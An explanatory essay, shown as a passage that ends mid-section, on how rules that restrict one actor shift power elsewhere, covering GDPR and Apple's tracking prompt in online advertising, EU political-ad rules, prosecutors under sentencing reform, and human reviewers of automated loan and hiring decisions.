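Advertisers want to reach people who are likely to buy and find out whether they did. Suppose a retailer pays Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to advertise a dog toy. Meta shows the advertisement on Instagram to people who watch dog videos. One of them buys the toy in the retailer's app, and the app reports the sale to Meta, which can then look for more people like her.

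Meta's record of the videos she watched is first-party data because Meta gathered it on its own service. The report of the sale is third-party data because one company passed it to another.

Companies often gather third-party data with cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser. A first-party cookie comes from the site she is visiting and might store the contents of her shopping basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose code runs on the page. If that company's code also runs on a news site and a health forum, the company can recognise her on all three sites and build a profile of her.

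Google needs other companies' data less than most firms do. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* points out that Google can follow people across its own search engine, YouTube, Gmail and Maps. A Google search for "dog toy" already reveals what the person wants to buy.

### Why a cost on sharing favours companies that rarely share

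The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Most websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Under the GDPR, a site that lets a vendor collect personal data has to tell its visitors and may share the liability if the vendor breaks the law. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

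Suppose a news site earns €6,000 a month through Google and €400 through each of five small advertising vendors. The new law adds €500 a month per vendor in paperwork and legal risk. If the site keeps all six, it earns €8,000 and pays €3,000, which leaves €5,000. If it keeps only Google, it is left with €5,500, so it drops the other five. Google's share of the site's advertising income rises from 75% to 100%, although Google earns no more. Google would earn more only if the small vendors' customers started buying their advertisements through it, which would be rerouting.

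Websites may also consider a large vendor safer. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, suggest that websites prefer vendors with the resources to survive a legal challenge. They also argue that the GDPR made sharing data within a company less risky than sharing it with another company. Google, for example, can manage the legal risk of using YouTube data in another of its services with one set of internal controls, whereas two separate companies would each have to trust the other's controls.

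The GDPR usually requires websites and vendors to get people's consent before tracking them, and a well-known service can get it more easily. Most internet users have used Google, so Google can ask them directly, and one consent typically covers many of its products. A small, little-known vendor has to rely on each website to ask on its behalf.

### What websites did when the GDPR took effect

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied which vendors websites dropped after the GDPR. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a browser that appeared to be in France, and recorded every vendor each page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors before the GDPR and 12.4 a week after it took effect.

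They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares. A market with ten equal vendors would score 1,000, and a monopoly 10,000.

| Change since before the GDPR | After one week | After 27 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors per site, all types | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, all types | +17.3% | +0.6% |
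| Concentration, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, and only part of the effect on advertising remained. The initial 17% rise in the index was also small in absolute terms, from 146 to 171. But this version of the index counts each of Google's services as a separate vendor, which understates the market's concentration.

Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competing vendor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen by 6%.

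Google still lost business by this measure. Johnson and colleagues' figures imply that the average site went from about 4.2 Google services to 4.0, a fall of 5%, while vendors outside Google and Facebook lost nearly a fifth of their placements on sites. Google therefore had a bigger share of a smaller market, but the vendor counts show no rerouting to it. Some money may have been rerouted, since Johnson and colleagues cite a newspaper analysis which found that Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market that year.

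Consent seems to have mattered less than the theory predicts. Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that didn't, so the websites' own choice of vendors probably caused the increase. However, a survey of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 found none that listed its vendors in the first consent message. Visitors therefore had little chance to favour well-known vendors, which makes the comparison a poor test of how people would respond to a request that named them.

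Under the GDPR, sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a mainly American site could face a large fine over a few European visitors.

The recovery by the end of the year is harder to explain. The number of vendors per site had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so some growth would have happened anyway. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have realised that they could add vendors again without much risk. Johnson and colleagues had no good control group, so they trusted the sudden drop more than the results for the rest of the year.

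Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. They estimated that Google's overall share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics (measuring what visitors do) and 0.4 points in advertising, but fell by 1.1 points in video players.

These changes are much smaller partly because the main data came from servers in California. A site that dropped a vendor only for European visitors would look unchanged in that data. Peukert and colleagues are also cautious about cause and effect, since other events could have affected websites around the same time. The two studies provide good evidence that the GDPR briefly helped Google against its competitors, and weaker evidence that it made a lasting difference.

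### Apple's prompt and the firms that relied on Meta

Apple made a more sudden change in April 2021, when it introduced App Tracking Transparency. Until then, each iPhone had an advertising identifier that apps could read by default. A retailer's app could send Meta the identifier of someone who had bought a dog toy, and Meta could match it to a person who had seen the advertisement on Instagram. Apps now have to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. About 80% to 85% of people who see the request refuse.

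*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. Some campaigns aimed for purchases, which usually happened outside Meta's apps, so Meta needed other companies' data to improve these campaigns. The rest aimed for clicks, which Meta could observe directly. After Apple's change, the proportion of people who clicked on an advertisement fell by 37% in the purchase campaigns relative to the click campaigns.

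Advertisers responded by moving roughly 5 percentage points of their spending to Google, but like the property developer who had to switch to lobbyists, they got less for their money. Aridor and colleagues compared online retailers that had depended heavily on Meta with retailers that had depended on it less, over the 18 months after the change. In the final version of the study, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) estimated that the more dependent firms' revenue fell by 8% to 40% relative to the others, depending on the method.

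Smaller firms bore most of the loss, mainly because they attracted fewer new customers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, small firms got about 60% of their traffic from Meta's advertising, compared with 30% for large ones. New shops rely more on advertising than well-known ones because they have fewer customers who come back without it.

The range of 8% to 40% is wide, and some of the fall may have had other causes. Online shops that grew quickly on Meta during the pandemic might have slowed in 2021 anyway, as people went back to physical shops. The drop in clicks is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing campaigns run by the same advertiser.

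Apple's change also shows that restricting data sharing doesn't help every large platform. Meta, one of the world's biggest companies, lost business because it relied on data about what people did in other companies' apps. To predict who will gain from such a restriction, a regulator would need to know where each company's data comes from, as well as how big it is.

### A platform that sets privacy rules for its competitors

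Apple sells advertising too, and it wrote the rules for its competitors. Its definition of tracking covers data from other companies' apps and websites, so it could use data from its own services without showing people the same request.

Publishers in the EU often had to ask users for permission twice, once under privacy law and once under Apple's rules. If half of users agreed to each request, and their two answers were unrelated, a publisher would get permission from only a quarter of them, compared with half for a company that had to ask once.

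In February 2025, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that Apple might be treating other companies unequally and favouring itself. The French authority ruled against Apple that year. It used Aridor and colleagues' findings to reject Apple's argument that the change hadn't hurt advertisers, according to the University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*.

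The German case ended in August 2026 with binding promises from Apple. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reported that Apple had four months to carry them out and must keep them for seven years. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), the new consent request will no longer show a warning hand or use the word "tracking". Publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and they will get ways to avoid asking the same person twice. The German advertising federation ZAW (2026), which represents companies that wanted Apple's rules changed, thinks the decision also gives them a good basis for claiming damages.

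Poland's authority followed in October, ordering Apple to change its rules after finding that other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple's own advertising avoided (Warsaw Business Journal, *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy*, 2026).

Google faced a similar objection when it planned to block third-party cookies in Chrome, the most popular web browser. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) describes the concern that this would hurt competing advertising companies, which relied on those cookies far more than Google did. Google dropped the plan in July 2024, and in April 2025 it also dropped a proposed message asking Chrome users whether to allow the cookies. Its competitors kept their cookies and continued to track Chrome users who never change their settings.

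### Whether people are tracked less

Supporters of privacy rules can reply that the rules exist to protect people from tracking, and that competition authorities can deal with concentration separately. The German case supports the second point. According to iClarified's *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (2026), the Bundeskartellamt accepted that Apple may protect its users beyond the legal minimum, but objected to the unequal treatment.

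Fixing the competition problem can still leave users worse off. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects the German changes to make consent requests longer and more complicated. Some people refused tracking because Apple's question was short and a little alarming, and they may agree to a friendlier request without reading its full 4,000 characters.

A regulator could instead restrict what large companies do with their own data. The Digital Markets Act, the EU law behind the dispute over Apple's app-store fees, requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from their different services. That reduces the advantage of owning many services without making it easier for anyone else to track people.

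The evidence that tracking itself has declined is mixed. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in third-party cookies after the GDPR, although the total number of outside companies that websites contacted was soon growing as fast as before. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no visible change in the distribution of trackers in mobile apps.

Apple's rules didn't remove many trackers from apps either. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the rules took effect. The average number of tracking libraries (ready-made tracking code) stayed roughly the same. Some apps had also begun to identify phones by fingerprinting, which Apple forbids. Fingerprinting combines details such as the phone's model, language and settings until they point to one device.

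However, counting trackers can be misleading, because the same code collects much less once it can't read the identifier. The advertisers' losses are probably better evidence, since a privacy rule that stops much tracking will probably cost advertisers money. If Meta had been able to replace the missing data with fingerprints, its campaigns would not have become so much less effective.

Concentration isn't always bad for privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) points out that when a new tracking company enters the market and websites add it to the ones they already use, concentration falls but more companies can follow each visitor. Someone worried about strangers buying her medical history might prefer that only Google had it, while someone worried about the influence one company can gain by knowing so much about everybody would prefer less concentration.

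### Political advertising leaves Meta and Google

New EU rules that came into force in October 2025 require more openness about who pays for political advertisements and restrict the use of personal data to target them. The rules don't ban these advertisements, but Meta and Google stopped selling them in the EU, though politicians can still post for free. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties".

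Meta and Google gave up little revenue by leaving. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, reports that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election, a tiny sum for either company. The group thinks both would probably have stayed if the rules had covered only transparency and checks on advertisers' identity. A restriction meant to make a channel more expensive can therefore close it completely if a few companies control it and earn little from it.

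The AfD, Germany's main far-right party, had accounted for only 2.75% of that spending, or about €385,000. The Greens had spent around ten times as much, and the two largest centrist parties about five times as much each. When the advertisements disappeared, the AfD lost very little and still had its large audience for unpaid posts. Who Targets Me argues that this probably contributed to the result of the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, though it doesn't think advertising decided the election.

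That argument rests on spending figures, and no comparison shows how people would have voted if the advertisements had continued. The pattern may also differ between countries. Going by figures that an Estonian party official cited, the right-wing populist Conservative People's Party spent about €75,000 on Meta in the last month before the 2023 parliamentary election, more than twice as much as the official's own party, Isamaa. An Estonian populist could therefore have lost more than some of her opponents if the advertisements had stopped.

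Estonian parties are putting more effort into unpaid posts for the next parliamentary election, according to Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026). Isamaa plans to invest in better material, and one of its officials mentioned the popularity of a colleague's gardening and cooking videos. He thinks unpaid posts can work better than advertisements, which voters may ignore during a campaign. Some of the effort, and perhaps some of the money, has moved from buying advertisements to making videos that attract viewers.

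This gives the platforms' ranking systems, which choose the posts each person sees, more influence over campaigns. A party could previously pay for advertisements to reach voters in a particular town, but now it has to make unpaid posts that the ranking systems will show to people who don't already follow the party. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) finds that campaigns in eastern Germany seem to have become more varied without the advertisements, but that ranking systems matter more and reward populism. Who Targets Me adds that political influencers still reach millions of people.

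Who Targets Me still found a few hundred advertisements on Meta that mentioned German parties, though few came from official campaigns and they reached hardly anyone. The problem looks more serious in Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) reports that social media platforms there widely failed to enforce their rules on political advertisements and on networks of accounts that hide who coordinates them.

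The European Commission met interested groups on 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the rules, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). Nobody can yet say how much of the influence once bought through advertisements has moved to unpaid posts. Meta used to publish who had paid for each political advertisement and roughly how much, but there is no similar public record of how often its ranking system shows a party's posts to people who don't follow that party. Researchers could learn more by comparing the reach of parties' posts before and after October 2025 in EU countries and in Britain, where Meta still sells political advertisements.

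## Limiting judges' discretion and shifting power to prosecutors

Critics of sentencing reform have long predicted that if a law limits what judges can decide, prosecutors will gain the power that judges lose. This would resemble what happened at Meta, where ranking systems gained influence over campaigns when political advertisements disappeared, although nobody had planned that.

American criminal laws often allow a wide range of sentences. A person convicted of computer fraud can get anything from no prison time to 30 years, according to *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014). Two judges could therefore punish the same crime very differently, and reformers wanted to prevent that.

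One way to limit judges' discretion was sentencing guidelines, a points system that sets a narrow range of sentences based on the crime, its circumstances and the offender's record. Federal judges had to follow such guidelines from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Another way was mandatory minimums, sentences that judges normally can't go below, and federal judges must still follow them.

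Sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimums depend on the crime of conviction, and prosecutors choose the charges. About 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors rarely have to prove those charges at trial.

### One burglary and two possible charges

Suppose a man commits a burglary and police find a gun in the car he used. Rehavi and Starr use this case to show how much the prosecutor can decide. She can charge him with burglary alone or also argue that he carried a firearm during a violent crime. The gun charge has a five-year minimum, which he would serve after any sentence for the burglary.

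Suppose also that burglary has no minimum, and that the judge thinks two years is the right sentence for it.

| Charge | Lowest possible sentence | Sentence if the judge gives two years for burglary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary | No prison time | 2 years |
| Burglary and the gun charge | 5 years | 7 years |

The man did the same thing in both cases, but the prosecutor's choice adds five years and the judge can't remove them.

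The gun charge can lengthen his sentence even if the prosecutor later drops it. Suppose he has a 70% chance of losing at trial. His expected sentence is then 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 years with the gun charge, but only 1.4 years without it. The prosecutor offers to drop the charge if he pleads guilty to burglary and admits to facts that would raise the sentence to four years. He would probably accept, since four years is less than 4.9. Judges usually go along with facts that both sides have agreed on, so he gets four years, and the record of his conviction shows no mandatory minimum.

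### Testing the theory in Minnesota

Criminologists call this shift the hydraulic displacement of discretion, meaning that discretion removed from one stage of a process will reappear at a stage the reform doesn't cover. The idea goes back at least to a 1978 article by the law professor Albert Alschuler, two decades before Issacharoff and Karlan used the same metaphor for political money. Unlike a blocked donor, who looks for another use for her own money, a judge whose discretion is limited loses power to someone else, who may not have asked for it.

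Miethe (1987) complained in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* that by the 1980s most researchers assumed that limiting judges' discretion shifted it to prosecutors. He tested this assumption in Minnesota, whose unusually strict 1980 guidelines based sentences only on the severity of the crime and the offender's record but left prosecutors unregulated. If the assumption was right, the shift should have shown up in prosecutors' offices there.

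Miethe compared samples of 1,273 to 1,738 convicted felons from eight counties, one from before the guidelines and two from after.

| | 1978 | 1980–81 | 1981–82 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average severity of the most serious initial charge (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Felons who had a charge dismissed in a plea bargain | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Felons who had a charge reduced in a plea bargain | 13% | 9% | 8% |
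| Felons who got an agreement on the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |

The severity of charges hardly changed and charge reductions became rarer, although prosecutors who had gained power might have been expected to file harsher charges and then bargain them down. Miethe also found that race, sex, marital status and employment had not, on the whole, become better predictors of who got a deal, though unemployed felons became less likely than others to get an agreement on the sentence.

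He thought that prosecutors' daily dealings with judges and defence lawyers had kept them in their old habits. Many offices also had their own plea-bargaining policies, mostly informal. But his samples included only convicted felons, so they couldn't show whether prosecutors had changed which cases they dropped entirely.

A bigger problem is that prosecutors can gain power without changing their habits. Suppose a prosecutor reduces one charge in ten both before and after a reform. Before the reform, the judge could give the same sentence for either charge. Afterwards, the lesser charge means probation and the greater one means prison, so each of the prosecutor's choices has much more effect on the sentence. Miethe's results are therefore good evidence that the guidelines didn't make charging much more unequal, but weak evidence that prosecutors gained no power.

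### Charging less to avoid a harsh law

During the 1990s, several American states passed "three-strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, looked at people arrested for crimes that these laws targeted. He found that prosecutors became significantly more likely to prosecute them for lesser crimes that the laws didn't cover.

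In these cases, prosecutors used the discretion taken from judges to shorten sentences. The legislature had wanted every third-time offender to get a long sentence, but prosecutors could avoid that by bringing a lesser charge. The charge alone isn't enough to tell why a prosecutor did this. She may have thought the long sentence unjust, or she may have wanted to avoid a trial against a defendant who now had a strong reason to fight.

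Prosecutors don't always soften harsh laws. Kessler and Piehl found that the effects of a sentencing law can extend to crimes that share legal elements with the one it targets, and concluded that prosecutors were using their discretion to maximise punishment. So a legislature that limits judges' discretion can't assume that prosecutors will be either more lenient or harsher than the judges would have been.

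### Who faces a mandatory minimum

Rehavi and Starr followed 36,659 men through the federal justice system from arrest to sentence. All were black or white US citizens whose cases reached prosecutors between 2006 and 2008. The main sample excluded drug crimes. The researchers compared men in the same court district who had the same arrest offence and similar criminal records, ages and education.

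Rehavi and Starr found that black men got sentences about 9% longer than comparable white men did. Prosecutors had brought a charge with a mandatory minimum against 7.5% of the white men and an estimated 12.4% of comparable black men. When Rehavi and Starr also adjusted for this charging decision, the gap in the typical sentence fell to about 4%. The charging decision could therefore explain more than half of a difference that people might otherwise have blamed on judges.

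Two men arrested under the same offense code may have done different things. Rehavi and Starr checked the arresting officers' available notes for weapons, child victims and other signs of a more serious crime. Accounting for these details didn't reduce the gap, but the notes were short and can miss a lot.

The study also doesn't show that sentencing reform caused prosecutors' power. It has no data from before the guidelines, and by 2006 judges had more freedom than they'd had in decades. It measures how much a charge mattered at that time, but a test of displacement would have to show that charges had come to matter more.

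### Drug cases that reach exactly 280 grams

Researchers got a much better test in 2010, when the Fair Sentencing Act raised the amount of crack cocaine that carried a ten-year minimum sentence for trafficking from 50 grams to 280. The new figure had no special significance before then. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined about 50,000 crack cases from 1999 to 2015. The share recorded at between 280 and 290 grams rose from 0.5% to 3.8% after the change.

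A prosecutor can influence the drug quantity because the law counts all the drugs a person was responsible for trafficking, not just what police found on him. She can add amounts that an informant describes, or hold one member of a group responsible for what the whole group sold.

About 80% of the increase in cases at 280 grams matched a fall in cases between 50 and 280 grams, which suggests that most of the increase did not come from dealers with far more bargaining the amount down. The increase was also larger in cases that went to trial, where there was no plea bargain. Prosecutors' files showed a cluster at 280 grams, but police seizures did not. Only about 20% to 30% of prosecutors seem to have been responsible. Prosecutors whose cases had clustered at a threshold in one district tended to show the same pattern after moving to another.

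Most of the reform survived. Before 2010, about 39% of the cases in the sample fell between 50 and 280 grams, the range that Congress removed from the ten-year minimum. If all of the 3.3-point increase at the new threshold came from that range, prosecutors cancelled the change for roughly 9% of these defendants, which is the displacement rate counted in cases. Tuttle also found that the Act reduced sentences overall. But Tuttle's 2023 version cites a conservative estimate that being recorded at 280 grams added one to two years to a defendant's sentence.

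The increase was 3.4 percentage points for black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. This comparison is less certain than the overall increase, because the data include only 544 white defendants after 2010. Federal offices also don't assign cases to prosecutors at random, so some prosecutors may have had more cases in which a large amount was plausible.

Until June 2013, a judge only had to find it more likely than not that the defendant had trafficked enough drugs to trigger the mandatory minimum sentence. That month, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that a jury had to find this beyond a reasonable doubt. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases with 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. Tuttle found a drop immediately after the ruling, which suggests that some of the earlier amounts rested on weak evidence. But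 the estimate for the 60 days on either side of the ruling is too imprecise to rule out chance.

### When prosecutors are restricted too

If prosecutors have gained too much power, one possible remedy is to restrict them as well. In August 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told federal prosecutors to stop charging mandatory minimums in low-level, nonviolent drug cases where the defendant had little criminal record. They could do this by leaving the amount of drugs out of the charge.

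In *Charging Leniency and Federal Sentences*, Didwania (2026) found that prosecutors largely complied but sentences hardly changed. In an earlier draft, *Mandatory Minimums and Federal Sentences*, she estimated that mandatory minimum charges fell by about 24% among the defendants most likely to qualify, while their sentences fell by at most 7%, and not at all when she used other defendants as a comparison group.

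She thinks this happened because other parts of federal law and practice reinforce the minimums. For example, the judge typically determines the amount of drugs before sentencing even if the charge doesn't mention it. Many of these defendants could also have avoided a minimum before 2013 by giving prosecutors information, but Didwania found no evidence that this explained the result. Her study is a reason not to judge a reform by whether officials follow it, since Holder's policy would have looked successful from the charges alone.

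### Why the studies disagree

Prosecutors were powerful long before these reforms. Department of Justice Canada's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* reports the argument that minimums add "teeth" to the discretion prosecutors already have, rather than giving them new discretion. How much power a reform adds depends on how tightly the charge fixes the sentence. A federal gun charge left the judge much less choice than Minnesota's guidelines, which called for prison for only about 20% of convicted felons and left judges a lot of freedom over the rest. Minnesota prosecutors may therefore have had little to gain in most cases by changing how they charged, which would help explain why charging there changed little.

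The studies also used very different records. Tuttle could compare drug quantities at several stages, and a cluster just above a legal threshold is easy to see, but a prosecutor's decision not to mention a gun may leave no trace in court data. *Displaced Discretion* attributes the lack of tests of the hydraulic theory to the scarcity of data on charging before conviction. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from researchers using data in which displacement would have been hard to see.

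Outside checks probably matter as well. The *Alleyne* ruling let defendants credibly threaten to challenge a doubtful amount before a jury, and fewer cases then involved amounts at the threshold. But having a reviewer isn't enough. Federal grand juries formally approve serious charges, yet Rehavi and Starr cite a figure showing that prosecutors get the charges they ask for 99.9% of the time.

### Measuring the decisions that come first

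A prosecutor's charge is an upstream decision, meaning one made before a case reaches the official decision-maker. A score cutoff is another when an automated system settles most cases before a human sees them. Anyone who restricts the final decision also needs to measure the upstream ones, preferably starting a few years before the restriction.

Studying only the final decision can hide the problem completely. Suppose two men commit the same burglary with a gun in the car, and the prosecutor adds the gun charge for only one of them. The judge gives each man the lowest sentence the law allows. A researcher who compares people convicted of the same crimes will find that the judge treated everyone equally, although one man will serve five more years. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, criticise earlier research for adjusting for the recommended sentence,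 because this leaves out any unfairness in the charging and bargaining that produced it.

A state planning new guidelines could avoid this by recording the police account, the first charge, any charge the prosecutor threatened or dropped, the facts both sides agreed on and the final sentence. Researchers could then compare people accused of similar conduct and check whether unusually many cases fall just above a threshold. An independent lawyer could review a random sample of files to find cases where a gun was involved but nobody mentioned it.

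The arrest record may itself be unreliable, because police choose how to describe a crime and a prosecutor who helps with an investigation can influence the record. Rehavi and Starr therefore repeated their analysis without cases in which prosecutors obtained an indictment before the arrest, and the gap stayed about the same.

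## Requiring human review of automated decisions

Many laws now require a person to review decisions that computers make about jobs, loans and medical care, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight as one way to limit AI. But a reviewer can have the final say and still have little power, like a judge when strict guidelines tie the sentence to the charge the prosecutor chose.

### One loan application

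Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's system uses her income, her debts and how often she has moved. She has moved three times in two years because she worked on short hospital contracts, but the system has no way to record the reason. It gives her a score of 590 out of 1,000.

The bank has set the cutoff at 600, so the system recommends rejecting the applicant. If the cutoff had been 580, the system would have recommended approving the loan, and nobody would have looked at her file, because the bank sends only recommended rejections to its reviewers.

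A loan reviewer opens an applicant's file, finds "reject" already selected, and agrees with one click. He has three minutes for the file, and to disagree he would have to write an explanation and get his manager's approval, which takes another 15 minutes. If he approved the loan and she didn't repay it, his name would be on the file. If he wrongly rejects her, the bank will never find out, because she won't get the chance to repay.

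The people who chose the data, set the cutoff and designed the reviewer's screen probably had more effect on the result than the reviewer did. So did whoever decided how much time the reviewer gets and what happens when he disagrees. A law that only requires a human to make the final decision does not regulate these earlier decisions.

### Moving the cutoff

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank and the system recommends rejecting 3,000 of them. The reviewers reverse 4% of these recommendations. Then the bank raises the cutoff, and the system recommends rejecting 3,500.

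| | Old cutoff | New cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended rejections | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Reversed by reviewers (4%) | 120 | 140 |
| Final rejections | 2,880 | 3,360 |

The new cutoff adds 480 rejections, while review prevents only 140. To get back to 2,880 rejections, the reviewers would have to reverse 620 of the 3,500 recommendations, or almost 18%.

However, the reversal rate might rise above 4%. The extra 500 applicants have better scores than the other 3,000, so reviewers may be more willing to approve them. But even if reviewers reversed half of these extra rejections, the number of final rejections would still rise by 250.

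A bank could also use the cutoff to offset the effect of a stricter review rule. Suppose a new law makes reviewers more careful, and they reverse 8% of recommendations. With the old cutoff, final rejections would fall from 2,880 to 2,760. If the bank raises the cutoff until the system recommends 3,130 rejections, the total returns to about 2,880, and the displacement rate is 100%, counted in rejections. The law may still have helped, because reviewers now reverse about 250 recommendations instead of 120, and some of the reversed recommendations were probably bad mistakes, but loans are no easier to get overall.

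Reviewers can be careful and still have a low reversal rate. If the system is wrong about 5% of the people it recommends rejecting, reviewers who reverse 4% of those recommendations could be catching most of its mistakes. To find out, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Most oversight policies assume that a reviewer will notice when the computer is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and concludes that most research contradicts this assumption. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and 14 stress that staff can use their own judgement. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input but don't define the term.

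People accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often detained defendants before trial when a risk-assessment tool had recommended releasing them. Green also points out that the reviewer's task is harder than the original one, because a government adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

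Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy in rating the mammograms fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

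Training doesn't solve it either. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% consulted it. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice shown to one group, which scored significantly lower than the group shown correct advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

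Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had made the résumés about equally good, so participants gave up little by following the advice. Reviewers might resist more if they saw the system reject an obviously better candidate.

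### Reviewers who disagree often

Reviewers can disagree with a system often and still not prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

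The professionals followed the two systems equally often, despite the warning. Those who had no AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men.

Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more in the experiment by always following its advice. Their reversal rate was therefore far higher than the bank's 4%, but the discriminatory system still shifted the results in the direction of its bias.

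People may even override a system to look good. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how image concerns affect people's use of AI advice. Participants knew that the advice was 85% accurate, and their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Image concerns made them follow the advice 4.5 percentage points less often. Each rejected recommendation lowered their chance of being right by about 60 points, and their overall accuracy fell by the expected 2.7 points (0.045 × 60).

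### What makes review work better

The effort needed to reject an automated decision seems to matter a lot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Some participants only had to say when a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures. A reviewer who must spend fifteen minutes justifying each reversal has a much stronger reason to agree than these participants had.

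Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bank could choose sceptical reviewers, though it would have to check that they didn't also reject good advice.

The evidence on paying reviewers for accuracy is mixed. Bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made people more likely to override the AI and get the answer right. The two studies used different tasks, and a bonus can only help if the reviewer can work out the right answer. It would also be hard to pay a loan reviewer for accuracy, since the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

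Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the computer's. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Green cites earlier experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved the results. However, this takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole case, which the bank may have bought the system to avoid.

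Wilson and colleagues found that a short exercise can also help. Taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before reading the résumés made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

### Where reviewers changed the outcome

Human involvement appears to have made a real difference at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the results for 58,765 vacancies.

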